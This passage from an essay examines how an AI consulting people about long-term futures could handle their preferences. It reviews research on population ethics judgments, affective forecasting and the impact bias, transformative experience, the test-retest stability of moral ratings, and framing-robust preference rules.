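These participants saw both numbers, so they almost certainly noticed the difference in size. They preferred more happy people when the numbers were small, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1.5 million. By that standard, future A is thousands of times too large and future B hundreds of thousands of times too large.

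Several participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions ruled it out and the researchers had dropped people who did not accept that assumption. Similarly, some students refused Nozick's machine because it might break down. In other experiments, participants also cared about a population's average happiness, which does not change when a civilisation grows and everyone stays equally happy. They even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total.

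Caviola and colleagues asked another group about adding one very happy person to a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. Participants thought this improved the world, rating it 4.74 on average on a scale where 4 meant equally good. Yet the first group had slightly preferred a happy civilisation without nine billion extra people. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the added person was much happier than everyone else and so raised average happiness. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in its findings about adding people. He expects such judgments to depend strongly on which populations people can choose from.

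The intensity of happiness and suffering also affected people's answers less than simple addition would predict. In another experiment, 356 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and said what share would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with very mild unhappiness and happiness at −1 and +1. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy people suffered extremely, participants required 82% to be happy. If one person at −100 cancels out 100 people at +1, the share should be above 99%. When the happy people were extremely happy and the others only mildly unhappy, participants required 62%, although just over 1% would be enough on the same assumption.

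Participants may have taken "mildly happy" to mean much more than +1, which could explain the 82%. The 62% is harder to explain this way, because mild unhappiness would have to outweigh extreme happiness. Participants may instead have felt that most people in a worthwhile world should be happy, however intense the feelings on either side. An AI could respect that principle, but if it took the 62% as a measure of intensity, it would wrongly conclude that mild unhappiness outweighs extreme happiness.

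The required balance may also depend on whether people judge a world or decide to create it. When Caviola and colleagues described happiness as similar to falling in love and unhappiness as similar to torture, participants wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people who considered pushing a button to create a new world wanted roughly 100. The Center campaigns for giving priority to suffering, and the two questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a person who pushes the button is responsible for the suffering in the new world, as someone who told an AI to bring about future B would be.

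## Can people foresee how a transformed world would suit them?

Whatever weight a respondent gives to a trillion lives, she also has to judge what one of those lives would be like. She will probably imagine herself in future B and predict how she would feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting. People usually know whether an event will please or upset them, but they often overestimate how strongly and how long it will affect them. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and other psychologists call this error the impact bias.

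### Professors waiting for tenure

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) studied how professors at the University of Texas at Austin felt about tenure, a permanent post that the university grants or refuses after some years. They asked 33 assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in general, from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy), at various times in the ten years after being granted or refused tenure. They also asked 67 former assistant professors, 47 who had won tenure in the previous ten years and 20 who had not, how happy they were.

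| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1 to 5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6 to 10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points to their happiness in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5, which could be due to chance. Their forecasts for the later years were fairly accurate, so they foresaw that they would recover from a refusal but not how soon.

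Only seven of the people without tenure had received the decision in the previous five years. The groups may also have differed from the start, since those who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one. Gilbert and colleagues therefore followed the same people through an election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted that their happiness would fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but it rose to 5.33. They had also unexpectedly come to think better of the winner, George Bush, before he took office.

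People predicted the effects of good events more accurately than those of bad ones. Single students' predictions of how happy they would be in a relationship matched the reports of students who were in one. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one, but students with a recent break-up reported 5.42. If this pattern holds for whole futures, a respondent who dreads life in simulated surroundings is more likely to be overestimating its effect on their happiness than one who looks forward to it.

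### Attention and adaptation

One cause of the impact bias is focalism, thinking only about the event and forgetting what else will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team winning and overlook upcoming deadlines at work. In an earlier experiment, fans made less extreme forecasts after writing down how much time they would spend on other activities in the days after the game, though they still overestimated the game's impact.

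Another cause is what Gilbert and colleagues call immune neglect. People have mental defences against bad news, such as finding excuses or deciding they never wanted a job they didn't get. These defences work best when unnoticed, so people leave them out of their forecasts. In one experiment, students learned from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians that they had the worst of three personality types. A program is easier to dismiss, so people should recover faster from its verdict. Students who only predicted their reaction did not allow for this difference.

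Both causes could distort a forecast about future B. A respondent will probably picture the simulation itself, while the people living there would think mostly about their work, meals and arguments. People born there would not have to get used to it.

### How much of the bias comes from the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual method exaggerates the bias. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time after it. They later ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they are thinking about the event. If so, the prediction and the later report are about different feelings.

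Researchers surveyed 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Students who supported John McCain predicted that they would be unhappy if Barack Obama won. After the election, the researchers asked some of these students how happy they were in general, and their answers were 1.44 standard deviations happier than their predictions. Others said how happy they were about Obama's victory, and their answers almost exactly matched their predictions. In a follow-up study, 75% of students who had predicted their happiness "in general" said they had taken the question to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind.

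Levine and colleagues then combined the results of 84 studies, grouped by how and when the researchers had asked people about their actual feelings.

| What researchers asked about | When they asked | Average overestimate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 |
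| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had omitted studies that contradicted them, miscoded others, and merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They calculated that the 0.37 should be 0.53 and the −0.01 should be 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

Levine and colleagues defended their method in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They had tested how quickly feelings fade. One group predicted how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper article about a child's death, and averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, and the difference could be due to chance. The average was 3.41 among people who answered two questions about the writing before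 rating their feelings, and 2.93 among people who watched a neutral two-minute video before doing so. A delay of a few minutes can therefore make an accurate forecast look biased.

The two sides disagree mainly about feelings towards an event. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. Levine and colleagues reduced this error by clarifying the question, but students still overestimated how much a disappointing exam grade would affect them.

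For a choice between futures A and B, the error about happiness in general matters more than any error about how people would feel when they thought about the change. Someone who says she would hate living in a simulation may be right about how she would feel whenever she thought about it, but people in B might rarely think about it. She could still object to B for reasons other than happiness, as many people who refused the experience machine did. She may care whether her life is real even when she is not thinking about it.

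### Forecasts that hold up

The newest evidence is *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), in which 209 Australian adults predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then reported their feelings in the moment through short phone surveys that day. People who expected a better or worse day than usual generally had one. They overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points out of 100 and their negative feelings by about 6. When they predicted a whole week, they overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points. In a second study, 69 people predicted each morning how they would feel about the event they were least looking forward to that day. Their errors averaged about 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

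A meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found that people are often wrong about how strongly they will feel but better at predicting whether they will feel more or less than usual. The average correlation between predicted and actual feelings was only 0.28, according to Levine and colleagues, so predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's feelings.

People forecast best when they predict whether an event will be pleasant, how they will feel while thinking about it, or which of two familiar days will be better. Moeck and colleagues' participants had lived through thousands of days much like the next one, but nobody has lived through a day in future B.

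### Healthy people's forecasts about illness

Serious illness changes a person's life more than an election does, and many people can report what it is like. Healthy people generally expect patients to be less happy than the patients say they are. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure, who depended on a machine to clean their blood, with healthy people of the same age, sex, race and education. Both groups recorded their mood on handheld computers at different moments over a week.

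Riis and colleagues found no evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people, who did not anticipate how well the patients had adapted. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the patients rated their mood in a typical week slightly higher than the healthy group did (0.78 against 0.67, where 0 is neutral), but the average of their moods during the week was slightly lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The patients made a similar mistake about health. According to The Psychologist, they thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill. People who have moved from one way of life to another may therefore misjudge the one they left.

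Heather Lacey and colleagues (2008) tested whether differences in how people use the rating scale explain the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings, and concluded that they do not. A patient may use "good" to mean good for someone on dialysis, so equal ratings could hide a real difference in mood. Recording moods as they occur helps with errors of memory, but it does not ensure that two people mean the same thing by a number.

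Surveys that follow the same people for years show less adaptation. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated that people who become disabled recover only 30% to 50% of the wellbeing they lose, depending on the severity of the disability. Richard Lucas (2007) found little recovery. The dialysis study was also too small to rule out a moderate difference. Healthy people probably do exaggerate the misery of illness, but that doesn't mean people can adapt to everything.

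Patients also care about things other than happiness. George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel (2008) describe people with colostomies, who wear a bag to collect their waste. These patients reported being about as happy as other people, but said they would give up some of their remaining years to live without the bag. An AI that replaced people's judgments of future B with a better forecast of their mood would ignore preferences like these.

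### Tastes that change

A good forecast also has to allow for changes in what a person likes. The Happier Lives Institute (2025), in *Affective forecasting*, lists projection bias separately from errors about how strong or lasting a feeling will be. Projection bias is the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) described it with a formula:

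Predicted value = (1 − α) × value given future tastes + α × value given present tastes

The parameter α measures how much a person's present tastes bias her prediction of her future ones. If α is 0, she predicts them correctly, and if it is 1, she assumes her tastes will not change. Suppose a woman would rate life in simulated surroundings at 2 out of 10 with her present tastes, but at 8 after ten years of living there. If α is 0.5, she will predict a rating of 5, halfway between the two. An AI that knew α, her present rating and her prediction could calculate the 8.

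The best evidence for projection bias concerns hunger and the weather. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, 42% of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. Michael Conlin and colleagues (2007) found that customers were about 4% more likely to return winter clothing ordered from a catalogue if the weather was 30°F colder on the day they ordered it.

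People misjudge how much hunger and cold affect them, even though everyone has felt both many times. They may misjudge a change they have never experienced even more, but neither study can show how much more. An AI that estimated α from data on snacks and winter coats would have no good reason to trust the corrected rating for future B.

People also seem to underestimate how much their character and values will change, which Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) called the end-of-history illusion. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, asking some how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected these to change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite musician perform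 in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite from ten years ago perform now.

One criticism is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a survey that had measured the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. Remembered changes were close to the measured ones, but predicted changes were too small. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found that the difference between remembered and predicted change was smaller in Japan than in the United States, so its size may depend on culture.

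People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to become two points more sociable or two points less. His best single prediction is that his score will stay the same, even though he is certain that it won't. Small predicted changes therefore do not prove that people expect to stay as they are. This does not make their forecasts more useful to an AI, because a man who does not know which way his values will move cannot say whether future B would suit him.

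### Nobody to ask

People can reduce these errors by asking someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large, yet most of the women thought the photograph and profile would be more helpful.

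Nobody can give such a report about future B as a whole, but people who spend much of their time in virtual reality could report on one part of it. Direct experience can correct a forecast. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023), participants predicted stronger emotions than they felt when they experienced the same events in virtual reality.

An AI could simulate a resident of a transformed world and ask the simulation how it feels. The answer would be the AI's own forecast, even if it sounded like a firsthand report. A small community that tried out that world's way of life could give real reports, but its first members would be volunteers who already liked the idea. Reports from their children, who had not chosen that life, would be better evidence.

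### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot forecast the outcomes of some choices in the ordinary way. In one of her examples, you are deciding whether to become a vampire. Your friends, who have all become vampires, say that they love it but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks that real choices, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

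Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both epistemically transformative, meaning it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative, meaning it changes what you care about most. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, explain how such experiences affect decisions. On Paul's account, people should make a major choice by imagining each outcome from the inside, judging how much they would value living it, and choosing the one with the highest expected value. But someone who has never had a transformative experience cannot imagine it properly, and even if she could, she would be judging it by values that the experience would replace.

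The vampires' praise does not help much either, because becoming vampires may have made them value what vampires have. The same problem affects an idealised preference, meaning what someone would want after more information, reflection or experience. The experience that would inform her about future B could also change what she wants.

Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. Wanting to discover this could be a good reason for one person to move into a community like future B. It is a weaker reason for creating the whole of future B, since people born there would not be discovering a new life.

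Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's argument against the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected. They reasoned that if transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should make larger errors in predicting how happy these experiences will make them. They found four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of other experiences, with 4,104. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for the transformative experiences and 0.70 for the others. They concluded that Paul's main argument is mistaken if prediction errors are a good measure of how well people can imagine an experience.

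This evidence is useful but limited. The close match depends on only four studies, and on Mathony and Messerli's judgment about which experiences were transformative. They used happiness as a proxy for how much people would value an outcome, although Paul thinks a life can be worth choosing for what it reveals even if it makes someone less happy. Their result also shows only that people forecast transformative experiences as badly as other experiences. The people in these studies knew about their possible futures from others who had lived them, but nobody has lived in future B.

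### Weighing present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has answered both parts of Paul's argument. The first part is that you cannot know how much you would value the experience. Pettigrew (2015) replies that you can treat this as an uncertain fact, like tomorrow's weather. You can estimate how likely you are to be glad you had children from how many people like you are glad they did. Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about strangers rather than her own understanding of her future. That objection has less force against an AI that advises a whole society, since governments routinely rely on statistics. The greater difficulty is that we have no statistics about people living in future B.

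The experience also changes your values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes choosing the option that does best on a weighted average of the values of your past, present and future selves. You might give more weight to a future self who will share many of your memories and concerns than to one who will not.

An invented example shows what happens when this method is applied to futures A and B. Suppose people today rate A at 7 and B at 3. People living in A would rate A at 8, and people living in B would rate B at 9. If people today get a weight of w and the later people get the rest, the two futures score:

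A = 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w

B = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Future B ranks higher if the weight w is below 0.2, and Future A ranks higher if it is above. The method therefore gives an answer only once someone has chosen w, and a small change in w could reverse the result. A person can base the weights on how closely her later selves are connected to her, but people born in 300 years are not anyone's later selves, so this basis does not apply to them.

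The ratings are also hard to establish, because the 9 is a forecast of what people in B would say and nobody can check it in advance. A 9 in B may not mean the same as a 9 today, just as a patient's "good" may not mean the same as a healthy person's. The method also gives a high score to any future whose inhabitants are content, even if they were trained to want very little. Pettigrew's proposal works better for a woman deciding whether to have a child, because she can ask parents and can expect to share much of her later self's outlook.

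### Big decisions and small steps

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the same kind of choice before Paul did, in *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006). A big decision, in her sense, changes a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person makes it knowingly, and the option she rejects stays on her mind. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy.

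A man may have reason to avoid parenthood before he has a child and reason to be glad of it afterwards, and his values may be consistent at both times. Ullmann-Margalit thought there was no rational way to choose between the two sets of values, whereas Pettigrew thinks a person can combine them. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, a respondent might forecast her life in a transformed world perfectly and still have no standard for deciding whether her present dislike or her future contentment should count.

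She also noticed that people often avoid big decisions by drifting, taking one small step after another, each seemingly easy to reverse, until they have a life they never chose. Small steps would have an advantage for an AI that consults people about a 300-year plan. Each step would resemble the life people already have, and they forecast best about familiar things. They could also try each step and report on it before taking the next. But each step would change the tastes by which people judged the next one. Society could reach future B with majority support at every stage, even though most of the people who took the first step would have rejected B if it had been described to them.

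## How can one tell a stable answer from an artefact, and what is an unstable answer worth?

An AI that consulted people at every step of a 300-year plan would get some conflicting answers. A respondent who favours future B in March and future A in June may have changed her mind, reacted to a different wording, or had no preference in either month. The AI should follow her new answer in the first case, correct for the wording in the second and look for guidance elsewhere in the third, so it needs a way to tell these cases apart.

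### Asking again and asking differently

The simplest test is to repeat the question later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, score a person by how often she gives the same answer when a question is repeated. For answers on a scale from 0 to 100, they suggest treating two as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other. On yes-or-no questions, someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.5, so a score that low suggests a non-attitude.

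How unstable people's answers look depends on how exact a match the researcher requires. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people rate sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, and then rate them again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least a little, but only 14% changed enough to alter the person's verdict.

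The strength of a preference also matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and judged some of the pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an AI should ask people how strong their preference is as well as what it is.

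Another test is to reword the question without changing the facts. An AI might ask whether B is better than A, and on another day whether A is worse than B. People sometimes pass this test easily. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced annotators scored AI answers under reworded instructions, and their scores agreed at 0.80 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But they had practice at the task, and respondents comparing whole futures would not.

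To test whether an answer is stable, the same person needs to see both wordings. Most framing studies show each wording to a different group, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that this design cannot accurately show the extent of the effect. As with the polls about pausing AI, totals can stay steady while people switch in opposite directions.

An AI can also reverse the order of the options. If a respondent favours whichever future comes first, she may be answering carelessly or anchoring on the first description. Or the AI can check whether her answers to related questions fit together. For example, someone who favours B because nobody ages there should usually welcome a drug that slows ageing. This check is weak when all the questions come in one sitting, because people may stay consistent with an arbitrary first answer, as in the noise experiments.

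Finally, a real preference should predict behaviour. We can test this for flats and snacks, but not for A and B, because nobody can act on a choice between them.

Someone could pass all these tests and still mislead an AI. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. Similarly, one respondent may take "simulated" to mean fake and another artificial but real, and so answer different questions. To discover this, an AI would have to ask them what they took the question to mean.

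### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these tests on data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge an AI's answers and the AI learns to produce answers that they rate highly. They sort people's ratings into four kinds:

- A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values.
- A constructed preference carries some information, because it shows which considerations the rater had in mind at the time.
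- A measurement artefact comes from the procedure, as when a rater misreads the task.
- A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though the attitude may be weak.

One of their data sets, PRISM, contains ratings of conversations with AI systems. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One rater saw an AI respond to "Hello" with a friendly offer of help and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed cases, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was looking for.

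These proportions describe only conflicting ratings. The sorting also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. By that standard, a respondent who wavers over future B would have a constructed preference rather than a non-attitude, because death and the reality of friendships give her plenty to weigh.

Ghafouri and colleagues think constructed preferences can have some value. They would accept someone's choice of one option in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, provided that the variation comes from relevant considerations and not from surface wording or the order of the options.

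The other data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to an AI are. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

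These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. An AI trained on everyone's ratings would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained only on ratings from the more consistent raters.

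The steadier raters' standard is not necessarily the better one. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict himself, so part of the link between consistency and high scores may come from the limits of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve the trained AI.

### Who should get the kidney?

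The largest of these tests of repeated moral judgments concerns transplants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the facts and swapped the patients' positions each time so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

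Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often in the harder comparisons, where the facts were evenly split between the two patients, than in the easiest ones, where seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

In the least stable comparisons, answers departed from the usual one 20% of the time, which is more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance. Chance here is below 50% because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would still have a "usual" answer, the one that came up more often. Over six repeats, he would depart from it only about 34% of the time.

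Keswani and colleagues also modelled how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. They sorted participants by whether their answers and their weights stayed steady. Both were steady for 147 people, both were unsteady for 153, and only one was steady for the rest. An AI model trained on some of a person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher when predicting that person's other choices in the unsteady group than in the steady group.

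Many of the steadier people came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Their early answers are the better guide if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Choices alone cannot show which happened, and Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons. Reasons can also mislead, since people sometimes defend a choice they did not make, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

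Neither study was about unprecedented futures. Their participants judged concrete cases they could picture, and the kidney study covered days rather than decades. Futures A and B resemble the harder kidney comparisons, because some of their differences favour A and others favour B, so answers about them could be at least as unstable. That is an extrapolation, and people's convictions about death might make their answers steadier.

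### What a hundred answers are worth

If an AI finds that answers vary, it could simply ask more questions and take the average. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose the AI wants to know how much better a respondent thinks B is than A, with positive numbers favouring B. A simple model splits each answer into three parts:

answer = value + frame effect + slip

The value is what the AI wants to learn. The frame effect is the shift in the answer caused by a particular wording, and it is the same whenever the AI uses that wording. The slip comes from things like mood and distraction, and it differs every time. Suppose the three parts are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, so the AI's uncertainty about the value is 1 before it asks anything.

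Let E be the variance of the total error in the average answer. The uncertainty left after asking is then:

uncertainty left = 1 / (1 + 1/E)

With one question, the error is one frame effect plus one slip, so E = 1 + 1 = 2. The remaining uncertainty is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

If the AI asks the same question 100 times, the slips nearly cancel out and their variance falls to 1/100. The frame effect is the same every time, so it does not cancel. E is therefore 1.01, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.50.

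If the AI instead asks once in each of ten different frames, the frame effects and the slips both average out. E is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, and the uncertainty left is 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17, far less than after 100 repeats of one question.

This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But every description might make life in a simulation sound duller than it would be, or lead people to ignore the same consideration. All frames would then share an error, with a variance of, say, 0.5. However many questions the AI asked, E couldn't fall below 0.5, and the uncertainty couldn't fall below 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33.

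| What the AI asks | E without a shared error | Uncertainty left | Uncertainty left with a shared error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| One frame, 100 times | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Two frames, once each | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ten frames, once each | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 100 frames, once each | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited frames | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An AI that picks whichever future the average answer favours would match the respondent's value about 70% of the time after one question, 75% after 100 repeats of that question and 87% after ten frames. With the shared error, it could never do better than about 80%, however many questions it asked.

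The model also shows how little a repeat test can prove. Two answers to the same question share the value and the frame effect, which make up two of the three units of variance, so their correlation would be 0.67. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found almost the same figure for moral dilemmas. Their result could have other causes, but it is compatible with the value accounting for only a third of the variation in answers.

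An AI could measure the frame effect by also asking in different frames, since those answers would correlate at only 0.33. It could not detect the shared error this way, because that error would raise the correlation to 0.43 and make people's values look more stable than they are.

### Unsure, but with nothing left to ask

In the off-switch game, a robot that is uncertain about a person's wishes has a reason to wait for that person's decision. But uncertainty gives an AI a reason to keep asking only if the answer could change what it believes or does. After 100 repeats of a question in one frame, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.5025, and a million more repeats would lower it only to about 0.5. If each repeat takes even a little of the respondent's time, the AI should stop asking.

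Suppose an AI has used every frame it can think of, and the error those frames share leaves its uncertainty at 0.33. Its best estimate is that the respondent values B above A by 0.3. There is still about a 30% chance that she values A more, and further answers would not reduce it. Running out of useful questions therefore does not show that the AI knows enough to act.

The model also assumes that there is a value to find. It defines the value as whatever remains when frame effects average out to zero, but they do so only over a particular set of frames, which someone has to choose. In the British extinction study, 23.5% of people found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 50.3% did in the version with the reminder. A survey that used each version half the time would report 37%. If nine in ten people saw the reminder, it would report 48%, and if one in ten did, 26%. Interviewing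 more people could make each of these figures very precise, but it would not show which mix of versions was right.

If a respondent has no preference before the AI asks, the "value" may be only an average over the frames the AI's designers picked. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point against researchers who think better statistical models of noise can solve the problem. A model with more parameters can describe the variation in people's answers, but it still treats every answer as a noisy reading of some preference, even when the respondent has none.

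### Counting only what holds in every frame

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule under which one option counts as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the frame. If she chooses one option in some frames and the other in others, the rule leaves them unranked instead of averaging her choices.

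The casino players chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If choosing and pricing are two frames for the same decision, the rule ranks neither bet above the other. It can still rank some options when the conflict between frames is limited. Suppose a woman would ask for at least 40 cents to hear an unpleasant noise after thinking about a low price, and at least 60 cents after thinking about a high one. In both frames, she would hear the noise for 70 cents and refuse it for 30, so the rule can rank those offers against silence. It can't rank an offer of 50 cents, which she would accept only after thinking about the low price.

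If someone picks an option from a set in even one frame that counts, the rule cannot rank another option in that set above it. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that the rule's rankings cannot be circular, so an AI that followed them could not be exploited in the way that an experimenter can exploit an inconsistent gambler.

Because of this caution, the rule often gives no ranking. Adding a frame can remove rankings but never create them. If an AI kept inventing new ways to ask about A and B, it would probably find one that reversed almost anyone's answer, and the rule would then not rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel concede that people's choices across every conceivable situation might be so inconsistent that they are nearly useless as a guide.

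They therefore allow an analyst to leave out frames in which people misunderstood their options. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing both described, and the other when part of the information is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. An AI could likewise set aside answers about future B from people who thought the simulation might break down even though the AI had told them it would not. Many people who refused the experience machine had the same doubt about the machine, despite being told it would work.

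Bernheim and Rangel find problems with two other shortcuts. If an AI goes with the answer that a person gives in most frames, the result means little, because anyone can change the count by adding variants of a frame. Favouring the frames that occur most often is also a problem, because people may think best in a rare one.

An AI could also show the person her two conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by, which is close to what Kahneman had in mind with the theatre tickets. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this is one more choice made in one more frame. The AI would need a reason to give that choice special authority. If it asked her to choose between her first answers and her later verdict, it would need another choice to settle that one, and so on without end. So choices alone cannot settle which choices count, though other evidence might, such as a sign that she understood the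 options better the second time.

The rule also depends on distinguishing frames from facts, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may do this differently. The two suggest asking whether a feature affects what people will experience or only how they choose. The colour of a car affects the experience of owning it, so it is a fact about the car. An arbitrary number heard before naming a price is a frame. By this test, whether the surroundings in future B are simulated is a fact about B, so an AI that left it out of one description would be offering a different future.

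### People who would give the same answer either way

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires an AI to know how a person would answer in every frame, but in many surveys each person sees only one frame. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) shows how to estimate the preferences of people whose answers don't depend on the frame, even when nobody can tell which people they are.

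Their example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65% agree when they have to opt out. Customers who take the trouble to reject the default would presumably make the same choice if that choice were the default. So the 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out, 75% in all, would choose the same way under either default. Of these, 53% (40/75) want to share their data. The other 25% of customers go along with the default.

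In general, let Y(0) be the share who choose an option in the frame that discourages it, and Y(1) the share who choose it in the frame that encourages it. Among people who would answer the same way in both frames, the share who prefer the option is:

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

In the extinction study, the control version serves as the discouraging frame and the reminder as the encouraging one. In the control version, 23.5% found extinction uniquely bad, and with the reminder, 49.7% did not. The method therefore implies that about 73% (23.5% + 49.7%) would have given the same answer to both versions. Of these, about 32% (23.5/73.2) find extinction uniquely bad, with a range of about 26% to 38% from sampling error alone. In the American repeat of the study, the method implies that 79% would have given the same answer to both versions, and that 24% of these find extinction uniquely bad.

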